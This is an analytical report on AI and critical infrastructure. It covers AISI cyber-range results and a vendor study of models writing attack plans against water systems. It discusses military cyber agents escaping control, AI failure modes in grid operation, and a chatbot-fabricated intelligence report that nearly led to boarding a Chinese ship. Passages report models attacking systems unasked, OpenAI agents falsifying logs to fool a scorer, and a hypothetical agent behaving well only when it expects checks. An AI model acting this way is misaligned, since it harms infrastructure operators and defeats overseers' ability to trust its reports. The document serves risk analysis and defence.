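Cooling Tower is the AISI test range closest to a power or water plant. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Claude Mythos Preview failed it in April, getting stuck among the ordinary office computers and never reaching the industrial part. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

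The warning was sensible. About a month later, a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. The industrial steps evidently did not require a specialist model or human help. With only ten attempts, though, the result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The Cooling Tower range, which has industrial equipment, was also undefended, and the agent started with access to the network. Zero Energy has strong defences but no industrial equipment. Neither range shows how a model would perform against a well-run utility, which has both.

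### Attack plans on paper

*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, October 2026) describes a study by Frenos, which sells security for industrial systems. Frenos ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten AI models, including 2,520 in which the models tried to write a complete attack plan. The models received information about possible targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and had to work out the steps to a given objective.

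Three models produced a successful plan in about 90% of attempts. Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. Among the open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to run and modify, the best one from outside the US succeeded in 36.2% of attempts and the best American one in 5.2%.

Frenos has a commercial interest in alarming results, and outsiders cannot check or repeat its comparison because it did not name the models. The published figures also do not show whether a model scored badly because it lacked the skill or because it refused to help plan an attack. Refusals could explain some of the wide spread in scores, since it would be odd for an open-weight model to beat three frontier models on skill alone.

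The main limitation is that nobody carried these plans out, and a real plant may not match its documents, because engineers may have replaced a controller or rewired a pump since the drawings were last updated. However, Harry Thomas, Frenos's chief technology officer, said the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that better tools might have raised the scores.

### From the office to the machinery

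A well-run utility keeps its operational technology on a separate network from email, billing and maps, with only a few guarded connections between the two. An intruder who fully controls the office network, which is roughly what the agents achieved on Zero Energy, still has to cross into the operational network. The difficulty of crossing varies widely, and small water companies in particular may lack both the money and the staff to keep the networks apart.

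Attackers who reach the industrial controllers face unfamiliar equipment. Controllers stay in service for decades, come from many manufacturers, and do different jobs at different sites. An attacker may know that a switch belongs to pump 4 without knowing what happens to the town when that pump stops. In 2000, a man released hundreds of thousands of litres of sewage in Maroochy, Australia, by interfering with pumping station controls that his former employer had installed. AI may erode this protection faster than any other, because a model can read manuals and records quickly and, as Thomas noted, can keep working through long, tedious tasks.

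Many plants also have independent safety systems, which shut equipment down when pressure, temperature or speed leaves the safe range. The simplest are mechanical, such as a boiler relief valve that opens at a set pressure regardless of commands from the control computers. An attacker who orders something dangerous may therefore cause only a shutdown. Digital safety systems give weaker protection if they share a network with the controls they are meant to check.

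If all this fails, people can often run the plant by hand. When intruders cut off about 225,000 electricity customers in Ukraine in 2015, crews restored power within hours by working the switches manually. Manual operation takes trained staff and is harder for a whole grid than for a water tower, because electricity supply has to match demand from second to second.

These barriers do more to prevent lasting damage than to prevent interruptions. Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands, so even a failed attack may disrupt them. An agent exploring the network could also disrupt them by accident. Sometimes the operator stops the service as a precaution. In 2021, after criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, the company shut down its pipeline for several days.

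A current model with its safeguards off, operating outside human control in a poorly defended utility's network, could plausibly cause an outage of hours or days. The public tests do not show that it could destroy machinery across a region.

### Who would use these capabilities

Criminals and hostile states can use AI in attacks without it escaping anyone's control. They need a capable model with no working safeguards, and open-weight models are the obvious source. In the summer AISI found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months in 2025. A run on The Last Ones that cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheaper model was less capable.

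AISI was already testing GPT-6 Astra in September. If the same delay holds, an open-weight model with comparable skill would appear in the first half of 2027. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the latest gains in capability on that schedule.

On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, none of which involved new weaknesses (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what attackers want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. The headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) puts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure "within two years".

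Closed models are harder to misuse because the developer can train them to refuse and can monitor how customers use them. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to trick a model into helping with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Account monitoring might catch some of the requests that Astra did not refuse.

### What the models do unasked

A model that refuses a hacker's request may still carry out an attack nobody asked for. The evidence on GPT-6 Astra is mixed. OpenAI reported that it was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and keeping to its authorised task. In September, AISI found that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings may be correct, since a model can behave better across a broad set of tests and worse in one kind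 of situation. Better average behaviour would do little to reassure an infrastructure operator whose network resembled that situation.

Martin (2026) recounts in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google and Meta, like those from OpenAI and Anthropic, reached real systems during security tests over the summer. In most of the four companies' cases, the models used basic means such as exposed credentials. How often a model would attack anything during routine work at a utility is still unknown, and a better score on Zero Energy would not help estimate it.

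### Military cyber agents

This uncertainty doesn't apply to a weapon designed to attack networks by itself, because its owner gives it the intention to attack. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that such weapons are a more concrete danger than a rogue superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. They say warnings about superintelligence give governments little to act on because they show that a catastrophe is conceivable but not how it would happen. They also think military ethicists have concentrated too much on armed robots, since a robot that nobody can control, unlike software, eventually runs out of fuel and ammunition.

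Dubber and Lazar expect states to aim these agents at electricity, fuel and water, because threatening such services is a powerful way to coerce. A small country might also want a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government. Competition could push states to deploy the agents before testing them properly. An agent on the loose could copy itself across the world's networks, and defenders could never be sure they had found every copy.

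The paper acknowledges that there was no public evidence of anyone deploying such an agent, and that its weakest part was making the final decisions autonomously. AI has since become better at this. The proposed agent had a planning program in charge of several specialised ones, while on Zero Energy a single general-purpose model did both the planning and the research. Pursuing one narrow goal on an unmonitored network is still much easier than running a military campaign against an opponent who fights back.

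The best precedent for losing control of an AI cyberattack is a pair of self-spreading programs that used no AI, WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused more than $14 billion in damage in 2017. At least one of them must have cost $7 billion or more, five times the threshold for bounded loss of control on Apollo Research's scale. The US and British governments attributed NotPetya to the Russian military. It was aimed at Ukraine but spread far beyond. So a state has already released a cyber weapon that it could not confine to its target, using software much simpler than advanced AI.

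The comparison gives less support to their claim about replication. Those programs were each only a few hundred kilobytes, but a frontier model is vastly larger and needs powerful chips to run. Dubber and Lazar reply that thieves have moved hundreds of gigabytes out of large companies unnoticed, and that a model could hide on idle or neglected machines. They admit that splitting it across distant computers would slow it down. Even in the Hugging Face break-in, the models themselves stayed on OpenAI's computers.

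A dead hand deters only if the enemy knows about it. Yet in explaining why a ban would be hard to verify, Dubber and Lazar themselves point out that revealing a software weakness destroys its military value. A state could announce the agent and keep its methods secret, but then the enemy might not believe the threat. Most governments would also prefer a weapon they can call off to one that might spread to their own power grid.

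Dubber and Lazar criticise the superintelligence argument for relying on a series of uncertain steps, but their own argument also relies on several. A state has to build the agent, give it the means to copy itself and lose control of it. The copies then have to survive the search for them and get past the protections at real plants. If each of these five steps had an even chance, given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have about a 3% chance of happening. These odds are only illustrative, but they show why a detailed scenario is not necessarily likely.

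The argument that military agents could cause a loss of control is strongest on propensity, because it does not depend on the system developing aims of its own. A mistaken target or a recall order that never arrives would be enough. This makes the danger easier to plan for. Dubber and Lazar recommend separate networks, local manual control and offline copies of critical records, and they acknowledge that security experts have recommended such measures for years. These measures would also limit the damage from a criminal attack or a faulty software update, so a water company has good reason to adopt them even if no military ever builds such agents.

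## AI in the running of an electricity grid

An AI system could also black out a city without any attack, by giving the grid a wrong command during routine operation. Whether anyone could stop it in time depends on how a grid stays stable.

### How a grid keeps its balance

Power lines store almost no electricity, so power stations have to produce what customers are using at every moment. The frequency of the alternating current shows how closely supply matches demand. In North America it should be 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz), and the big generators spin in step with it. When a power station fails, the others have to make up the difference. At first the extra energy comes from the motion of their heavy rotors, so the rotors slow down and the frequency falls. When demand suddenly drops, the rotors speed up and the frequency rises.

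Engineers estimate the speed of the initial fall with a short formula:

rate of frequency change = (lost power ÷ system size) × nominal frequency ÷ (2 × inertia constant)

The inertia constant is the number of seconds for which the generators could supply their full output from the motion of their rotors alone. If a 60 Hz system of 50 gigawatts (GW) with an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 2 GW, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors, its frequency falls by (2 ÷ 50) × 60 ÷ (2 × 4) = 0.3 Hz every second.

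Calculating from the energy in the rotors gives the same answer. They hold 50 × 4 = 200 gigajoules, and the shortage drains 2 gigajoules, or 1%, each second. Because kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, a 1% loss slows the rotors by about 0.5%, which lowers the grid's 60 Hz frequency by about 0.3 Hz.

If the frequency falls to a set threshold, here 59.5 Hz, automatic switches called relays disconnect some customers to keep the power on for everyone else, which is known as load shedding. If nothing else responded, the frequency would fall that far in about 1.7 seconds. Normally other equipment slows the fall. Batteries can add power within a fraction of a second, and power stations open their valves to admit more steam, gas or water over the next several seconds. A central computer then adjusts selected generators. Human operators act over the following minutes, for example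 by ordering another plant to start.

On August 9, 2019, Britain's grid lost almost 1.9 GW of generation after a lightning strike. The frequency fell from its normal 50 Hz to 48.8 Hz, and relays cut off about 1.1 million customers. They had power again within 45 minutes. The railways took much longer to recover because software on some commuter trains had shut them down at the low frequency, and a technician had to restart them with a laptop.

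Solar panels, batteries and most wind turbines connect to the grid through electronics and do not naturally add inertia. If they replaced enough conventional generators to halve the inertia constant in the example, the frequency would reach the threshold in about 0.8 seconds. Faster equipment can compensate, but the grid then depends even more on automatic responses.

Nobody can read an alarm, interpret it and approve a response in 1.7 seconds. A utility that required human approval for every action would have to exempt its fastest protection or do without it. Engineers dealt with this long before AI by deciding in advance what each device may do. A load-shedding relay measures the frequency at its own substation, so it needs no instruction from the control room. It can disconnect only the customers on the lines it controls, which limits the damage if it fails. Utilities can likewise cap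 the amount of load an AI system may disconnect, and keep separate relays that it cannot alter.

### What AI does on the grid now

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load and some 1,250 generating units. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), its staff had two forecasting tools based on machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data. One predicts how much energy will remain in the grid's batteries, and the other predicts the demand of large flexible customers, such as cryptocurrency mines that can switch off when power is expensive. Both forecast up to a week ahead, at five-minute intervals for the first two hours. A third tool, still in development, checks market prices for errors.

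None of these tools opens a switch, but the price tool shows how a wrong number can still affect the grid. ERCOT found that most pricing anomalies came from faulty data fed to the program that sets each generator's output. Its existing checks could miss some problems for more than six months. If a learned forecast supplied data to such a program, it could affect how much the generators produce even though it issued no commands.

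ERCOT is also considering using machine learning to correct its predictions of inertia. If a model predicted an inertia constant of 4 seconds when the true value was 2, the operators might keep too few fast batteries on standby. They would then be unprepared when a power station failed, even though they had approved every decision themselves.

Language models could come closer to controlling the grid. ERCOT suggests that during an emergency they could read data from across the grid and recommend actions to the operators, including load shedding, but it lists the models' cybersecurity risks and poor grasp of physical principles among the obstacles. The operators would still decide, but they might have only a minute to overcome automation bias.

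AI is more likely to issue commands at the edges of the grid, where companies coordinate many small devices. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that utilities already use deep learning in demand response and in aggregating distributed resources. Demand response means getting customers to use less power at busy times, often by adjusting their thermostats or car chargers remotely. Aggregation means running many small batteries or solar panels as a single power station. The AI may only forecast what the devices can contribute, or it may also choose when to switch them.

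A utility could give an AI system control of enough thermostats to disturb the grid without connecting it to any high-voltage switch. One thermostat has a negligible effect, but switching off half a million air conditioners that draw 2 kW each would remove 1 GW of demand, as much as a large city might use. In the 50 GW example, the frequency would start to rise at 0.15 Hz per second.

Machine learning is also entering the protection meant to work when other systems fail. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, from PSRC, an engineering committee on relays, lists neural networks that detect high-impedance faults as an emerging application. One such fault, a live wire lying on dry ground, can start a fire or kill somebody while drawing too little current to trip an ordinary relay, so a learned detector could save lives. However, a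 utility that used similar models for control and protection could no longer assume that one would work when the other failed.

### New York's inventory

Regulators have begun asking utilities where they use AI. On September 17, 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days and to disclose their AI policies. The order began an inquiry, although Walton (2026) called it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. The commission has yet to judge whether the utilities' procedures are adequate.

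Most of the publicly known uses of AI by electric utilities do not involve direct control of the grid. Utility Dive reports that Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI in customer service, in inspections and mapping, and to find equipment that may be about to fail. The New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone data on vegetation, since a branch touching a line can cause an outage. National Grid uses GridCARE to find grid capacity for large new customers. A mistake in any of these uses could be expensive, and a missed fault could be dangerous, but people would usually have hours or months to correct it.

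The commission was worried about problems including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". It defined an AI system broadly, as one that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. This definition covers forecasts that a narrower one might miss, but it also puts a program that predicts tomorrow's demand in the same category as one that disconnects customers.

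The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that the utilities must report twice a year and state what kind of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The kind of model is useful to know but is a poor measure of danger, since a simple classical model that controls breakers deserves more scrutiny than a chatbot that answers billing questions. For each entry, the commission would also need to know who or what receives the output, how much load it can affect, and how long a person has to stop it.

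Connecticut may also review how its utility companies use AI. In October, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (Roman, 2026) reported that the attorney general, William Tong, had petitioned the state's utility regulator for a review.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the continent's grids, has proposed rules for computing sites that draw 50 megawatts (MW) or more from high-voltage lines, according to Utility Dive's *NERC advances AI, crypto reliability standards* (2026). The rules still need approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. They address a real danger to the balance of supply and demand, since about 1,500 MW of data centre demand dropped off the grid at once in northern Virginia in July 2024. But they cover data centres as electricity customers, and would not limit the commands an AI system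 could send to a grid.

### Four ways to get a command wrong

Safety engineers work out such limits using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It assumes that accidents happen when a system isn't kept within its safe bounds, even if every component works as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains the method's four steps. Engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, identify the commands that could be unsafe, and work out why someone or something might give them.

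A controller can act unsafely by failing to give a needed command, giving one that is wrong for the situation, giving one at the wrong time, or applying one for the wrong length of time. Barrett and colleagues studied people controlling systems that contain AI, and left AI controllers for later work. But these four categories apply to any controller, including an AI system with authority to shed load.

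| Unsafe command | Example | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The frequency falls below 59.5 Hz, but the AI is reading old data and sheds nothing | Relays that measure the frequency themselves and act without the AI |
| Wrong | The AI mistakes a normal evening rise in demand for instability and disconnects a region | A cap on the load it can disconnect, and a lock that blocks shedding while the frequency is normal |
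| Mistimed | The AI sheds 2 GW after other generators have already replaced the lost power, and the frequency shoots up | An expiry time of a second or so on each command |
| Wrong duration | The AI reconnects everyone at once, heaters and refrigerators all start together, and the frequency falls again | Reconnection in small steps that operators control |

Independent relays can shed load that the AI fails to shed, but they will not reconnect customers whom it disconnected for no reason. If it disconnects too many, the frequency may rise so far that generators shut down to prevent damage, turning the surplus of power into a shortage. So a grid that lets AI disconnect customers needs the cap on disconnections as well as the relays.

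One safeguard can also interfere with another. Operators sometimes need to shed load while the frequency is normal, because a line is overloaded. On August 14, 2003, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and for more than an hour its operators did not realise that they were losing lines. Investigators concluded that shedding about 1,500 MW around Cleveland could have stopped the blackout that followed, which affected some 50 million people. A lock that allowed load shedding only when the frequency was low would have blocked that command. A better lock would also check for overloaded lines, but engineers could set each extra condition wrongly.

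Barrett and colleagues expect errors in timing and duration to be especially hard to manage, because AI can act much faster than the people controlling it. Their only case study is about a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent monitors chats and flags possible bomb threats. In one scenario, the staff know that the agent makes mistakes but do not correct it, because they have come to depend on it. In another, somebody adds a keyword to the agent's instructions and it becomes less accurate overall. In a third, the agent predicts which of its decisions the staff will check and behaves well only in those.

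The first two apply easily to a control room. An operator may keep using a faulty forecast because the old method is gone, and a small change to a model's settings may affect its behaviour on days that nobody tested. The third requires a system more prone to deception than a load forecaster, though agents at OpenAI have falsified their logs to fool an automatic scorer.

Requiring an AI system always to obey its supervisors can make it less safe. For example, an agent might learn to recognise threats better than its supervisors can, and stop using the terms they chose. If they notice and force it back to the old method, it becomes more likely to miss a threat. A grid operator could make the same mistake by overruling a correct model, but might equally be right to overrule one that merely seems confident. Neither the operator nor the AI can show who is right by insisting, which is another reason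 to have independent instruments.

The case study shows that STPA can generate plausible failures, but it was hypothetical, so it does not show how often they happen. Barrett and colleagues also did not compare STPA with other methods, and they acknowledge that no method of this kind is guaranteed to find every hazard. Utilities can best use STPA as a checklist before giving an AI system authority over equipment.

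### Gartner's forecast

In February, the consulting firm Gartner (2026) predicted that misconfigured AI would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028, which makes the second row of the table sound imminent. The AI would be part of a "cyber-physical system", Gartner's term for any engineered system that connects computing to the physical world, from a robot to a power grid. The analyst Wam Voster suggested the cause might be "a flawed update script, or a misplaced decimal". In Gartner's example, a predictive model misclassifies demand as instability and cuts off power across regions or whole countries.

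The mechanism is plausible, but Gartner published no probability, data or method with the forecast, and referred its clients to a longer report. In its example, Gartner also assumes that modern grids rely on AI to balance supply and demand in real time, but by ERCOT's account, the tools it was using only produced forecasts. Other operators may use AI for more than forecasting, but a forecasting error has to pass through more people and software before it can black out a region than an error in a system that balances the grid directly.

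If "shut down" means a national blackout, past blackouts give a rough idea of how bold Gartner's prediction is. Turkey in 2015 and Argentina in 2019, both G20 members, lost power across almost the whole country. Failures on that scale have happened in the G20 a few times a decade from all causes combined. For the prediction to have an even chance of coming true over three years, each of the 19 member countries would need about a 1.2% chance of an AI-caused shutdown every year, which is not far below the rate for large blackouts of every kind. Gartner is therefore predicting that AI, which has no known case of causing such a blackout, will soon cause them almost as often as all other causes combined.

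A looser reading makes the prediction much easier to fulfil. "Infrastructure" includes railways, water and telecommunications as well as power, and Gartner did not say how much of a service must stop or for how long, so a two-hour failure of one city's trains could count. Someone determined to declare the forecast correct could also cite events in which the role of AI is debatable. In July 2024, for example, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and emergency call centres. CrowdStrike advertises its product as AI, but the fault was in ordinary software.

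The forecast would be properly confirmed only if investigators traced a large outage to a setting or an update in an AI model. They would also have to show that the model's output caused the shutdown, and that the shutdown would not have happened with the correct setting. An outage caused by a wrong number typed into a conventional control program would not count, even if the company used AI elsewhere.

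Gartner recommends testing every change on a "digital twin", a detailed simulation of the real system, and being able to undo changes quickly. It also recommends a "kill-switch" or other override that only authorised operators can use. Tarre (2026), in *Gartner warns misconfigured AI could halt G20 power*, points out that manual intervention and fail-safe design are old principles of industrial safety. They still need adapting to the speed of a grid. An operator could use a kill-switch to prevent further wrong commands, but only after the first had taken effect.

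To turn off an AI system safely, a utility also needs a fallback for any work the grid depends on. The grid can keep running without a system that only writes reports, but if the system has been coordinating thousands of batteries, the operator must already have another way to run them that is ready immediately.

### If the operators had to take over

In *Load-Bearing*, a December 3 study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid and other infrastructure. They expect it to gradually displace human workers, which would make society more reliant on it and leave people fewer opportunities to step in as a failure unfolds or to reverse course later. They recall that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats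 ever since.

Relays and automatic controls have long handled the first seconds of a grid disturbance, when people cannot react in time, so AI changes little there. Over the following minutes and hours, operators still telephone power stations, move power between regions and decide which customers to reconnect first. If they handed that work to an AI system and stopped practising it, they could not simply resume it in an emergency, though they might still be legally responsible for the grid.

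A utility can gradually become so dependent on AI that it can't readily go back to working without it, which is a passive loss of control. If it replaces its forecasting team with AI, it can cancel the software contract later, but by then the team will have found other jobs. The utility may also have connected thousands more batteries and car chargers on the assumption that AI would manage them.

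Pendleton and colleagues also observe that AI and infrastructure depend on each other, since AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications. After a complete blackout, engineers restart a grid from a few power stations that can start without outside power. If the software for planning the restart ran in a distant data centre, they would need working communications to reach it, and these may fail as backup batteries run down. Engineers could still use a paper plan kept in the control room.

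The electricity industry already has some safeguards that would apply to failures caused by AI. Operators must run the grid so that it survives the sudden loss of any single large component. A relay responds to low frequency in the same way whether a storm, a broken turbine or a faulty AI system caused it. The US Congress made reliability standards mandatory after the 2003 blackout. Operators also train for emergencies and maintain backups for their control centres. The rules also slow the adoption of new technology. ERCOT, for example, says that NERC's security standards limit its use of cloud computing, on which many AI systems run.

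This is a good argument against treating AI as a wholly new danger. Most of the failures in the table have safeguards that an engineer would have recognised 30 years ago. The argument is weaker where many failures share one cause. If several companies used the same model to run 5 GW of batteries, a bad update could make all the batteries stop supplying power at once. In the 50 GW example, the frequency would then fall by 0.75 Hz a second and reach the load-shedding threshold in 0.7 seconds. Operators who had prepared only for the loss of their largest power station would be short of reserves. They could fix this by treating the shared model as a single component, but only if they knew that the companies shared it.

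A grid's protection systems can also be unsuited to the emergency. When mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on April 28, 2025, load-shedding relays operated but could not prevent the collapse, because the voltage was too high and disconnecting customers can raise it further. The collapse took about half a minute and did not involve AI. The relays could fail just as easily if an AI system behaved in a way their designers had not anticipated.

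The other difficulty is that AI models are harder to test than relays, which have only a few settings that an engineer can check one by one. ERCOT says its models would need continual tuning as the grid changes, so a test result from spring may be of little use by autumn. Techniques for explaining a model's output can help engineers find errors by showing which inputs most affected a prediction. They do not prove that the model will work correctly in conditions unlike any in its data, and severe emergencies often involve such conditions.

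Utilities could measure how much they depend on AI before that dependence becomes a problem. On a quiet day, with staff ready to step in, an operator could switch off the AI tools and run the grid without them for a full shift. If the shift went badly, the utility would know what to rebuild while it still employed people who remember the older methods.

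## A false intelligence report on a Chinese ship, spring 2026

A wrong answer from an AI system can also reach people who do not know that AI produced it. In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an American military analyst asked a chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified components of a nuclear weapons programme in the cargo. The US military sent up aircraft and prepared to board the ship, and officials found the error just before the operation was due to start.

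Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on September 18. They relied on four unnamed people, who all described plans to intercept the ship. According to the extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said aircraft were already flying. Only one person called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, adds that neither the Pentagon nor the analyst's command, US Special Operations Command Pacific, responded to CNN's questions. Schuler and Slashdot both repeat CNN's reporting, so they do not confirm it independently.

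CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, so it is hard to judge how large the mistake was. The chatbot exaggerated a real clue if the cargo was vacuum pumps, which both uranium enrichment plants and food factories can use, but it invented the clue if the cargo was furniture.

### From a question to a boarding party

The analyst started with intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest and asked the chatbot a question about it. According to Schuler, the system combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. The analyst could have checked the answer against the manifest and the intercepts, but either did not do so or missed the mistake. The cause of the mistake is also uncertain. Three senators later called it a "potential AI-hallucination", but a model can also misread an ambiguous entry or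 merge the records of two ships with similar names.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Writing a report by hand is a partial check, because the writer has to say what each claim is based on and may notice that one has no support. Since 2007, written standards have required US intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate evidence from judgement. A language model can fluently describe a source's quality even if the source doesn't support the claim. By having AI write the report, the analyst probably lost the best remaining chance to catch the error without anyone else's help.

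The report then circulated within the military. A supervisor or second analyst could have stopped it by asking to see the manifest line that listed the components. It is unclear whether anyone reviewed the report before its release. A reviewer who checked only the spelling, classification marking and layout would have found little to correct.

The people who received the report began to plan an interception. They may have had little contact with its author, since the analyst's command covers the Pacific and the ship was in the Middle East. They could still have asked for the underlying intelligence before anyone took off, but officials looked at it closely only when the operation was about to begin. They then discovered both that AI had helped to write the report and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. (The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated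 information* credits an analyst with the discovery, apparently through a misreading of CNN, which credits officials.)

The late check may have been part of the procedure rather than luck. Aircraft can turn round, so a commander with an urgent report may sensibly prepare and verify at the same time. If the procedure required somebody to examine the sources before the boarding party left, then a further safeguard worked. If an official merely had a doubt and followed it up, the next false report might not be caught. CNN's description, in which officials "dug deeper", fits either version, and an inquiry would need to find out which is right.

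The source's remark about a war also needs some caution. War was possible, but no public evidence shows that it was likely. In 1993, the US accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed it, and it waited at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. The affair angered China but led to no fighting. Boarding a Chinese ship by force during a war would have been more dangerous than that agreed inspection, particularly if the crew had resisted or a Chinese warship had been nearby.

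### Why people believed it

Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence report. Officers cannot repeat the work behind every report they receive, so they judge reports partly by signs of that work, such as the right headings, careful wording and a classification marking. Those signs were reasonable evidence of effort when only trained people could produce such a document and needed hours to do it. A chatbot can now produce them in seconds, so they no longer show that a person reached the report's main judgement.

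Automation bias may explain the analyst's mistake. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed the effect in a simulated flight task in 1999. People with a computer aid that was usually right often followed its advice when it was wrong, even though other instruments they knew to be fully reliable contradicted it. An analyst with a chatbot is in a worse position, because the contradicting evidence is in documents they used the chatbot to avoid reading, while the people in the experiment had it on instruments in front of them.

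The same explanation does not work for the officers who planned the boarding. They could not have trusted a machine too much if they did not know that it had supplied the central claim. They trusted a colleague and an institution, so training officers to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless the report had included a notice that AI was used to produce it.

The combination of sources may have made the claim even more persuasive. A reader who sees public shipping data and secret intercepts side by side may take them for independent sources that agree. But if the chatbot supplied the connection between them, it was the only source for the claim about the cargo. The problem can grow as a report circulates, because a second office may repeat the claim in its own report and a third may then count both reports as evidence.

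Rare threats are also especially prone to false alarms. Suppose that analysts run the records of 10,000 ships through a chatbot and that one ship really carries nuclear weapons components. Suppose too that the chatbot always spots the guilty ship and wrongly accuses only one innocent ship in 1,000. It will then produce about ten false alarms and one true one, so the chance that any given alarm is true is

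1 ÷ (1 + 10) ≈ 9%.

These numbers are invented, and an analyst with good reason to suspect a particular ship would start from a higher probability. But they illustrate how a tool can classify 99.9% of ships correctly and still be wrong about most of the ones it flags.

There was some reason to believe the accusation, because it resembled an earlier case. *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a hostile newsletter article on the incident, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US special forces boarded a vessel in the Indian Ocean in late 2025 and seized Chinese-made components that officials thought were bound for Iran's missile programme.

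### Chatbots for three million people

The incident came a few months after the Pentagon had told its staff to use AI much more. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy that aimed to create an "AI-first" force. Schuler says its projects included AI support for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Another project aimed to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster. According to a memo quoted by the Jerusalem Post, the strategy would give all three million of the department's military and civilian staff access to leading AI models at every classification level.

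*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how US Central Command was already using Anthropic's Claude in the war with Iran through Palantir's Maven Smart System, and places AI "at the heart of American warfighting". The chatbot in the ship incident may have been a different system, and CNN's account does not establish that the analyst got it through the January strategy. According to Brittiney V, a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If so, a secure network would protect the secrets an analyst types in, but the answers would be no more reliable than those of the public product.

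Officials have serious reasons to want these tools. American agencies collect far more raw intelligence than people can read. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief expects AI to do "much faster" what now takes days or weeks. Opponents are using AI as well. A week before CNN's story, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped an Iran-linked user who was using Claude to compile targeting material on US naval forces. But Mitchell (2026) notes in *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* that some early results in the US services have fallen short of the hype.

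The Pentagon also has principles for responsible AI, which require systems to be traceable, reliable and governable and make personnel responsible for using proper judgement. The ship report seems to have failed the traceability requirement, since its readers could not see that a chatbot had identified the cargo. But these principles are not practical instructions for analysts. CNN found that commands used different tools under different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output.

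Some variety makes sense, because a chatbot that drafts a budget needs less checking than one that identifies weapons. A common minimum standard for any report that might lead to the use of force would still leave each command free to choose its own tools. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a staff shortage in the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI. As of February 2026, that office had filled three of its ten posts. A full staff might not have prevented the incident, since the office would not normally read individual intelligence reports, but seven more people could have helped to write and spread a standard.

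### Calls for an inquiry

Within days of CNN's story, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to Hegseth and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that they asked for inspectors general, the government's internal investigators, to have unrestricted access to the facts. They wanted tighter standards for intelligence that might prompt action "against a nuclear-armed adversary". They also objected that the administration had revoked National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 directive on AI in national security. The letter relied on public reports, so it does not corroborate the story.

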